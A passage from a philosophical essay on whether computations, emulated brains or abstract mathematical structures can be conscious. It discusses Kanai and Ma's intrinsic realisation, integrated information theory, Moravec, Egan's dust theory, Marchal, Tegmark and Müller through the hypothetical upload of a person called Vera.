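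The second premise looks like the weak point. A circuit can respond the same way to 2.0 volts and 2.1 volts whether or not anybody has a concept of 1. Lerchner accepts that circuits have stable states, and says only that it takes a mind to turn them into symbols. A functionalist can drop the word "symbol" and say that experience depends on how the stable states affect one another, which could be true even if labels need someone to assign them.

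The fifth premise would apply equally to brains. A channel in a neuron's membrane may open because of a voltage, not because anything hurts. Lerchner would presumably say that in a brain the physical activity *is* the pain. But a functionalist can say the same about suitably organised activity in a computer, so the premise supports neither side.

He also points out that a computer simulating photosynthesis makes no glucose. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* replies that making glucose requires particular chemistry, and that the dispute is about whether consciousness does too.

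### Divisions that belong to the machine

That paper and its companion on simulated consciousness, both from June 2026, develop the functionalist reply in detail. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* separates three choices that Lerchner's argument treats as one: how to label a machine's states, which boundary, variables and interventions to use when studying it, and how finely to divide its states. The paper concedes that labels are arbitrary, but says that evidence constrains the choice of boundary and variables, and that once we have made that choice, the machine's own behaviour can determine how finely to divide its states.

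The main difference between a division and a label is that only the division can be wrong. Saying that the gate responds differently to 2.0 and 2.1 volts makes a prediction that an engineer can check, whereas calling a high voltage 0 predicts nothing new about the gate.

Kanai and Ma turn this into a definition. A system that implements a computation also *intrinsically realises* it if the groups of physical states that stand for the computation's states are real divisions in the system, which make a difference to how it behaves. A way of grouping states has to meet five conditions:

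- Physical processes inside the system take it from one group to the next.
- Interventions on the system change its group in a lawful way.
- The resulting structure stays the same if we rename the variables.
- A group's causal role defines it, and not what it means to an observer.
- The present group, the input and any intervention together determine the next group.

These conditions exclude Putnam's rock, because if somebody had warmed it at 12:03, it might have entered a state that belongs to no group.

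The scratched stone is harder to exclude, because its lists of scratches, grouped by the count they represent, still follow the counter's rule. But none of the stone's behaviour depends on the count, since it does nothing different at 2 than at 3. Excluding it therefore depends almost entirely on the requirement that the groups make a difference.

Kanai and Ma also want to exclude machines that give the right outputs by the wrong means. Their example has two bits, x and y. At each step, x takes the old value of y, y becomes the old x XOR the input, and the machine outputs x. Three devices could produce identical outputs:

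- A machine with two registers that stores x and y and updates them at every step.
- An "unfolded" circuit that has a new pair of components for every step.
- A table that lists the right output for every history of inputs.

In the first device, an engineer can hold y at 1 by fixing one register, and this affects the rest of the run. In the unfolded circuit, she would have to fix a different component at every step, and in the table there is no y to fix. So only the first device has the same internal structure as the original machine, although all three produce the same outputs.

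They answer Maudlin in a similar way. The response a part would have given to an input that never came counts only if that part helps produce what the system is actually doing. Olympia's spare machines hang motionless, so their responses don't count. This seems better than a condition that any idle attachment can satisfy or spoil. But it may exclude too much, because a neuron that happens to stay silent for an hour still seems to be part of Vera's mind during that hour.

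Kanai and Ma prove from these definitions that if consciousness depends only on intrinsic organisation, any two systems with the same intrinsic organisation have the same conscious properties. They say that the proof is almost immediate and that the result depends mainly on that assumption. They don't show that consciousness is computational, or that any existing computer meets their conditions for a human mind. Their mathematics covers only deterministic machines that have finitely many states and change in discrete steps, and they have no general method for finding the intrinsic structure of a real system.

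They also leave open which level of detail, or grain, matters for experience. The eight-stop wheel counts from 0 to 7, but it also counts from 0 to 3 and alternates between odd and even. These are three different computations, and renaming the states can't turn one into another.

### Readings that share a structure

The condition about renaming suggests a simple answer to the puzzle about the gate. Whether the gate computes AND or OR depends on the labels, so it can't matter to experience. The way the output depends on the inputs could matter, but that is the same on both readings. If we swapped 0 and 1 throughout a description of Vera's computer, every AND would become an OR and every stored bit would change, but the parts would still affect one another as before. A functionalist can therefore say that both descriptions are of the same mind.

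This answer works only if the structure includes the machine's parts. In Stoica's construction, every run is a separate line of states, and all the lines have the same shape. A functionalist who ignored the parts would have to say that being asked your name feels the same as watching a cat, because each is just a point on such a line. Even with the parts included, the answer would fail if two different experiences had exactly matching roles. Pleasure and pain don't seem to have matching roles, since their causes and effects differ.

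Readings at different levels of detail don't share a structure, so they need another answer. Most of the coarse ones pose no problem, because nobody thinks that alternating between odd and even is enough for experience. If a coarse and a fine reading of Vera's computer both described a mind, they would presumably describe the same thoughts. That would again raise Pruss's question of how many minds there are, but it wouldn't cast doubt on whether Vera was in pain.

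### Letting the hardware decide

Integrated information theory (IIT) avoids the puzzle by identifying experience with the way a physical system's parts causally affect one another as an integrated whole, not with any program the system runs. Its *exclusion postulate* adds that a system has experience only at the grain at which this integration is greatest. It then doesn't matter whether a high voltage means 1 or 0, or which computations a machine runs. The theory would also settle Pruss's count, because two unconnected copies don't form an integrated whole and so can't be a third mind.

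IIT poses a problem for uploading because it implies that a faithful emulation can lack the experience of the brain it emulates. Kanai and Ma report a 2024 argument by Graham Findlay and colleagues that, according to IIT, a stored-program computer can match everything another system does without having the same experience. A computer's transistors have the same wiring whether it is emulating Vera or calculating her taxes, and that wiring need not resemble the connections in her brain. Hardware whose physical components affected one another as her neurons do might come closer to reproducing her experience.

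Unlike Lerchner's reason for doubting the emulation, this one doesn't involve an observer. It is compatible with much of the fading qualia argument, in which each chip takes over one neuron's place in the network. But a defender of IIT has to accept that if somebody then moved the work of all those chips onto an ordinary processor, Vera might lose her experiences while still describing them as vividly as ever.

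Kanai and Ma object that treating the transistors as the basic units is a choice made from outside. The units could instead be combinations of hardware variables, whose organisation might be much closer to Vera's. They also don't assume the exclusion postulate. Without it, the emulation could have experiences at its own coarse grain, whatever was true of the transistors. They don't claim to have disproved the postulate, but anyone who relies on IIT to reject an upload needs a reason to accept the postulate beyond the convenience of getting a single answer.

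## Whether experience needs a physical carrier at all

According to integrated information theory, Vera's experience depends on her hardware. Hans Moravec, the roboticist who was willing to attribute minds to a clock, concluded that experience needs no hardware at all. If he is right, the engineer can throw the brick away too, and Vera will lose nothing. Moravec tries to show that a simulated person's experiences never depended on a particular machine, and he doesn't rely on the formula for implementation being vacuously true when nothing physical is left.

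### Moravec's clock

Moravec (1998), in *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, starts with an ordinary weather simulation and argues roughly as follows:

1. The simulation is a set of numbers that a computer keeps changing. A separate viewing program turns the numbers into pictures of clouds, and the simulation goes on whether or not anyone runs the viewing program.
2. A programmer could store the numbers in another form, or scatter them across the machine, and a suitably altered viewing program would still produce the same pictures.
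3. If the form is strange enough, the viewing program becomes too slow to be useful. That matters to a forecaster, but not to somebody who lives inside a simulation and has experiences whether or not outsiders can see them.
4. In principle, a viewing program can be a huge table with a picture for every state of the machine. Some table turns the ticks of a clock into the history of any world at all.
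5. Anyone who has the table can read it at any pace, so the clock is unnecessary.
6. Neither the viewing program nor the simulation is now necessary, but the people in the simulated world still have their experiences. They must exist as abstract relationships, as Plato thought numbers do, and a computer, a robot or a book is only "a way of peeking at them".

Moravec accepts every possible decoding in the fourth step because he sees no obvious place to stop. But a test of how much work the decoding requires easily separates a short table of labels from the complete history of a world.

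There is also a gap between the first step and the fifth. The four-state counter doesn't need the labels when it runs on a wheel, because the wheel does the counting, and a table that already lists 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 doesn't need the clock, because it holds the answers. Moravec removes the viewing program in the first kind of case and the machine in the second, but he never describes a case in which both could be removed. Without the wheel and the table, only the abstract sequence remains. Many mathematicians would agree that the sequence exists, but the claim that it can feel something goes further.

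### The translating box

A year later, in *Existence as Ascription*, Moravec (1999) tells a story to make the conclusion more compelling. He assumes that a mind in a computer can be conscious, and imagines an AI that lives in a virtual world inside the same computer. An experimenter builds a translating box to talk to it. He is killed on his way home, and the box is destroyed. The computer keeps running, but nobody suspects that it contains anyone. Later, somebody finds the experimenter's notes and builds another box, and the AI tells a long story about its life in the meantime.

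Moravec concludes that the AI was its own observer all along. He says that if we allow one interpretation that exists only for an AI itself, we must allow every possible interpretation that contains a self-aware observer. All of them are equally real to their inhabitants, and he thinks our universe is one of them.

The first conclusion is convincing, and it agrees with the verdict that losing a key doesn't end an encrypted mind. But the computer in the story never stops, so the story doesn't support the further step from "nobody else observes it" to "it needs no process". Suppose somebody had unplugged the computer on the night of the accident and plugged it in again when the new box was ready. The AI would have carried on from where it stopped, with nothing to report from the years between. Moravec could say that those years exist anyway as an abstract continuation, but that assumes the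 conclusion. While the computer runs, something in it can do the self-observing, whereas in a stone all the observing is in the mapping that somebody applies to the stone, and the mapped AI can observe itself only if it already exists.

### Dust

Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) presents a similar idea, the "dust theory", in which a pattern of states can be a mind however widely the states are scattered through space and time. His character Paul Durham runs a digital copy of himself out of order, jumping ten seconds ahead and then computing the missing states backwards. The copy notices nothing unusual. *On Dust and Immortality* (2015) spells out the theory's assumptions, including that no rule has to produce one state from another, since the right states might occur by chance.

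*Dust*, a web page about the novel, objects that nobody could calculate the copy's final state, including its memories of the ten seconds, without first calculating the states that produced those memories. In *The Dust Theory*, a set of answers to readers' questions, Egan agrees that skipping those states is almost certainly impossible. He suggests that Durham could have computed the ten seconds in a disguised form first, and then produced the ordinary states in any order. But the disguised run might itself be conscious, as an encrypted emulation probably is, so the copy's memories would not show that the scrambled states had felt like anything. Egan also grants that the experiment proves nothing, because how Durham carries out the computation can't affect what the copy remembers at the end.

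Egan calls Moravec's ideas essentially identical to his own. One difference is that the dust theory still relies on physical states and gives up only the causal links between them, whereas Moravec gives up both. Egan says he takes the theory "not very seriously", although he hasn't heard a convincing refutation on purely logical grounds. Critics often object that conscious states must cause one another, but Egan thinks this misses the point, because the theory holds that causality is only correlation between states.

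### Marchal's argument from computationalism

Marchal (2004), in *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations*, tries to derive the conclusion from computationalism. He assumes that you would survive if a doctor replaced your brain with a suitable digital one, that all universal computers can compute the same things, and that arithmetical truths don't depend on any mind or physical universe.

Marchal then describes a series of teleportations. A machine in Brussels scans you, destroys your body and sends the data to Helsinki, where another machine rebuilds you. If it rebuilds you a year late, you can't tell. If machines rebuild you in both Washington and Moscow, you can't predict which city you'll find yourself in, although an outsider can predict everything that will happen. He argues that your uncertainty stays the same if one copy appears later than the other, or if the cities are simulations.

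Next he introduces the *universal dovetailer*, a program that runs every possible program a little at a time, so that one that never stops can't block the rest. If it ran forever somewhere in our universe, it would reach your present mental state infinitely often and continue from it in every possible way. The experiences you should expect next would then depend on all these continuations, and the laws of physics would have to emerge from statistics about them.

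A physicalist can answer that the universe is too small to run such a program. Marchal's last step is meant to block this answer. He argues that an engineer could reduce the physical activity behind an experience to nothing and still keep the right responses to other inputs by adding idle spare machines, like those in Maudlin's Olympia. He concludes that experience must belong to a type of computation, which exists in arithmetic whether or not anyone runs it. In a mailing-list post, he says there are no worlds, only "a web of dreams".

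Maudlin used the same kind of machine to argue against the link between computation and experience, while Marchal accepts the link and concludes that experience needs no physical carrier. A functionalist can reject both conclusions by holding that the dispositions of working parts matter, so the last step is no stronger than the argument about idle parts.

Marchal's version has an advantage over the stone and the recording. Arithmetic determines which states the counter would go through on all sixteen sequences of four inputs, not just one, and it also contains the two-bit counter with its separate bits. An abstract computation therefore has the right structure. But it seems to lack causation from one state to the next, which is part of Chalmers's definition of implementation.

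### The mathematical universe

In *The Mathematical Universe*, Tegmark (2007) assumes that reality exists independently of humans, and argues that a complete description of it could not depend on human concepts such as "particle". He holds that only a mathematical structure, meaning a set of abstract entities and the relations between them, can be described this way. He concludes that our universe *is* a mathematical structure, and proposes that all such structures exist equally. One might object that the universe could have this structure but also have other properties. Tegmark replies that those properties would have no observable effects. This reply will not satisfy someone who thinks that the feel of a pain is such a property.

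A mathematical structure doesn't change, so Tegmark compares it to an entire videotape, not to a single frame. A computer that specified our universe could store its whole history instead of computing it one moment at a time, and the data might fit on a memory stick if it compressed well enough. He finds it absurd that the existence of a memory stick could determine whether the world it describes is real. He leaves open whether a simulated world in some sense exists "more" if somebody also runs it.

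*The Tao of It and Bit* (2013) objects that a string of bits describes a world only in some language. In a suitable language, the string "0" could describe any universe, and the language itself would need a description in another language. This is a good reason to doubt that the stick creates anything. Tegmark agrees that it doesn't, because he identifies a world with the structure that all its descriptions share. His view is also more selective than Moravec's, which begins with any process under any interpretation. Tegmark excludes whatever lacks precisely defined relations, and tentatively suggests that only structures with computable relations exist.

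### A simulation with a predictable end

The computer scientist John Regehr considers ways to save computing time in *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?*, a blog post that takes its title from Tegmark. He uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The game can carry out any computation, so if a program can be conscious, some pattern in the game can be too. An algorithm called Hashlife stores how blocks of cells developed and reuses the result when the same block reappears, which can move parts of the grid many steps ahead at once. It seems that nobody living in the grid could notice. Regehr then supposes that a simulated universe is certain to run down to a known final state. A programmer could replace the first state with the last in a single step. If this differs from Hashlife only in degree, perhaps it is enough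 to set up the starting conditions without running the simulation.

The difference seems to be one of kind. Suppose the counter stopped at 3 instead of returning to 0. The inputs 1, 1, 1, 0 take it through 1, 2, 3, 3, and the inputs 0, 1, 1, 1 take it through 0, 1, 2, 3. Both runs end at 3, so somebody who knows only the final state can't tell which run took place. Likewise, a dead universe might look the same whether or not Vera had ever lived in it. Hashlife raises the same problem as a cached emulation, because it has to work out how a block develops before it can reuse the result. Jumping straight to the end, however, leaves out the inhabitants' lives altogether. A commenter on the post makes a similar point, that we learn nothing about what happened in between by skipping to the end.

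Regehr lists six ways to resolve the problem, including that self-awareness is ill-defined and that compilers should treat it as an effect they must not optimise away. He prefers Tegmark's view, on which simulations are windows into worlds that exist anyway. Another commenter replies that this doesn't answer the question. If I punch you and ask whether it hurt, you don't answer me by saying that all possible painful punches exist somewhere. Likewise, someone who asks whether the machine in front of her is in pain wants to know about that machine.

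### Having an answer and working it out

An image-recognition algorithm has the potential to recognise a cat, but it recognises nothing until something executes it. Similarly, one can say that a description of Vera's mind has the potential to be conscious but produces experience only when it is run.

A Platonist can point out that the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 is 6 whether or not anybody runs Euclid's algorithm. The dispute is about whether an experience is more like that fact or like the event of running the algorithm. Functionalism gives a reason to think it is more like the event, because functionalists define mental states by their causal roles, and numbers don't cause anything.

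Tegmark would probably say that our past and future are also parts of an unchanging structure, and that events are relations within it. Egan's remark that causality is only correlation would lead to the same conclusion. So the distinction between potential and execution doesn't refute either view by itself, since both deny that execution adds anything to the pattern. But it shows how much a functionalist would have to give up to accept them. Anyone who holds either view also has to explain why Vera's experiences have always depended so closely on her brain. When an anaesthetist interferes with her brain, she loses an hour, although the abstract pattern of an hour awake exists as much as ever.

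### Why experience is orderly

Egan himself doubts the idea because our universe follows far simpler and more uniform laws than observers would need in order to exist. If every arrangement of dust that contains an observer were real, he says, arrangements with chaotic surroundings would outnumber orderly ones by billions to one.

Suppose a lamp in front of Vera has been lit all day, and at each of the next 100 moments she might see it lit or unlit. There are 2^100 possible sequences, or about 10^30, and the lamp stays lit throughout in only one. If all these continuations exist and count equally, she should be astonished to see the lamp still burning at the end. It would also be incredible luck that everybody's expectations have come true throughout their lives. Accepting this theory would also undermine the evidence for it, because we learned about brains and computers by trusting that observed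 regularities would continue.

Marchal (2000), in *UDA (Universal Dovetailer Argument)*, acknowledges a version of this problem. If a brain has n two-valued inputs, it has 2^n possible next states, and giving them equal weight predicts that every experience will be white noise. He thinks we must weigh whole histories of computation instead, but says he has never been able to define the right weighting intuitively. Tegmark's view has a related weakness. *And the math will set you free* (2015) argues that it predicts only that our universe is complex enough to simulate minds like ours, which would be true of many universes that look nothing like ours.

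A commenter on *getting over dust theory* suggests that lawful worlds might contain a higher density of observers. This could explain some of the order we observe, since minds can't evolve in complete chaos, but it doesn't explain why there is so much more order than a mind requires.

### Giving simpler worlds more weight

The usual reply is that orderly worlds count for more because they are simpler. Moravec compares worlds to numbers and says we are more likely to stumble across 5 than 53783425456. In *Alternate deductive route to the existence of all universes* (Moravec 1999), he says we probably find ourselves in the universes that need the least initial information to explain us. Tegmark mentions a precise rule that gives a description of n bits the weight 2^(-n). Tomasik applies the same penalty on description length to interpretations.

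The lamp shows how much this can help. Suppose one 20-bit program keeps the lamp lit forever, while other programs each combine 20 bits of instructions with a 100-bit list of what the lamp does at each moment. Each list program has weight 2^(-120), and there are 2^100 of them, so their total weight is 2^(-20), the same as the always-lit program. The chance that the lamp stays lit rises from 1 in 10^30 to about a half. Once Vera has seen it lit 100 times, almost all the lists are wrong. A program that turns the lamp off after moment 100 is still possible, but it needs about seven extra bits to state that number, so it has roughly a hundredth of the always-lit program's weight.

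This answers the objection from order if we accept the weights, but it is not obvious why we should. If all structures exist in the same sense, it is unclear what a simpler one has more of. The views also differ on what to weigh. Moravec and Tegmark weigh worlds. *Summary of UDASSA* describes a theory, developed in discussions among enthusiasts for such ideas, that treats minds as patterns of information. The theory weighs each pattern by the chance that a universal computer would print it when given a random program. All the weights depend on the choice of language or computer. Tegmark calls this a major concern and says there is no obvious candidate.

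Müller (2017), in *Law without law*, offers the most developed version. Without assuming an external world, he describes an observer's present state as a string of bits. He assumes that the chance of the next bit depends only on that string, and that continuations short programs can produce are more likely. He proves that a regularity an observer has seen often enough will probably continue, and that it will eventually look to her as if she lived in a world with simple laws. The number of copies of her doesn't affect these chances. Even if random fluctuations had produced 10^90 brains in exactly her state, each about to see something bizarre, she shouldn't expect to see it, because any program that picks out those brains either has to contain a full description of her state or would hardly ever find it.

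Müller lets us choose any universal computer as long as we keep to it, and he counts a result as a prediction only if it holds for every choice. This deals with the arbitrariness honestly, but the theory then gives no definite probability for what Vera will see in the next minute. For some choices of computer, she should expect the lamp to go out. His working postulates also describe observers who never forget anything, which he admits is a deficiency.

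### What would be left for an upload to do

Moravec accepts that his view has alarming moral consequences. If a simulation only lets us see suffering that exists anyway, running a simulated torture is no crueller than writing a sad novel. He thinks our actions matter mainly because they affect which world we go on to live in, and he worries about tortured minds escaping from their simulations. Egan says that some people who believed the dust theory would become passive and others wouldn't. That seems right as a prediction of how people would behave, but it doesn't give believers a reason to act.

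In the comments on *The conscious tape*, one commenter asks whether we would have to switch on a dormant machine that contains a mind but has no connection to the outside. If the mind exists "in a Platonic sense", they say, we might as well destroy the machine. Another replies that the same reasoning would let us write down a coma patient's present state, start a stopwatch and declare that he is getting better. The first commenter answers that a patient who woke up would interact with the world, but this doesn't cover a patient with no working senses, who would be in the same position as the machine. Anyone who would insist on treating that patient has a reason to doubt that experience can exist without a physical carrier, although a view with terrible consequences can still be true.

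If Vera's mind exists without a carrier and no weights apply, an upload can't give her experiences or prolong her life, because every possible continuation of her already exists. Scanning her brain would only identify which of the possible minds is hers. Moravec compares the set of all worlds to a library of all possible books, where finding a book takes as much work as writing it because you have to choose every letter. The scan supplies the letters, running the emulation works out what she thinks next, and a loudspeaker lets her family hear it. A laboratory could honestly sell them conversations with her but not her survival, and if it went bankrupt, only the conversations would end. A faulty emulation would put them in touch with somebody slightly different.

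With weights, running the emulation might make it more likely that Vera's next experience takes place in the laboratory's computer. This follows from Moravec's view. He thinks that when we die, our consciousness continues in the simplest world that can still contain it, and he suggests that we may find ourselves "reconstituted in the minds of superintelligent successors".

Müller (2024), in *Algorithmic idealism*, begins with a dying patient who has paid a company to scan him and run him in a simulated world. The patient asks his doctor whether he will really wake up there. The doctor laughs and says there is nothing to know except that there is a human being now and will be a computer later. Müller thinks the question has an answer, although no outsider could test it, because the simulated patient would say yes either way. In his theory, the answer depends on how likely the simulated state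 is, given the patient's present state. He also claims that shutting down a simulation doesn't in general end its inhabitants' experiences. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) points out that this is a prediction of the theory, not something physics or computer science has established.

In an earlier paper, Müller distinguishes two ways of running Vera. A closed simulation takes in nothing from outside and "merely displays" a world that exists mathematically whether or not anyone runs it. An open simulation receives information from our world, so in the long run the simplest program that produces Vera's states has to include part of our world. What we do then affects what she is likely to experience, and mistreating her becomes a real wrong. So on Müller's theory, the laboratory can influence Vera's life only by talking to her, and running her in perfect isolation would make no difference to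 her.
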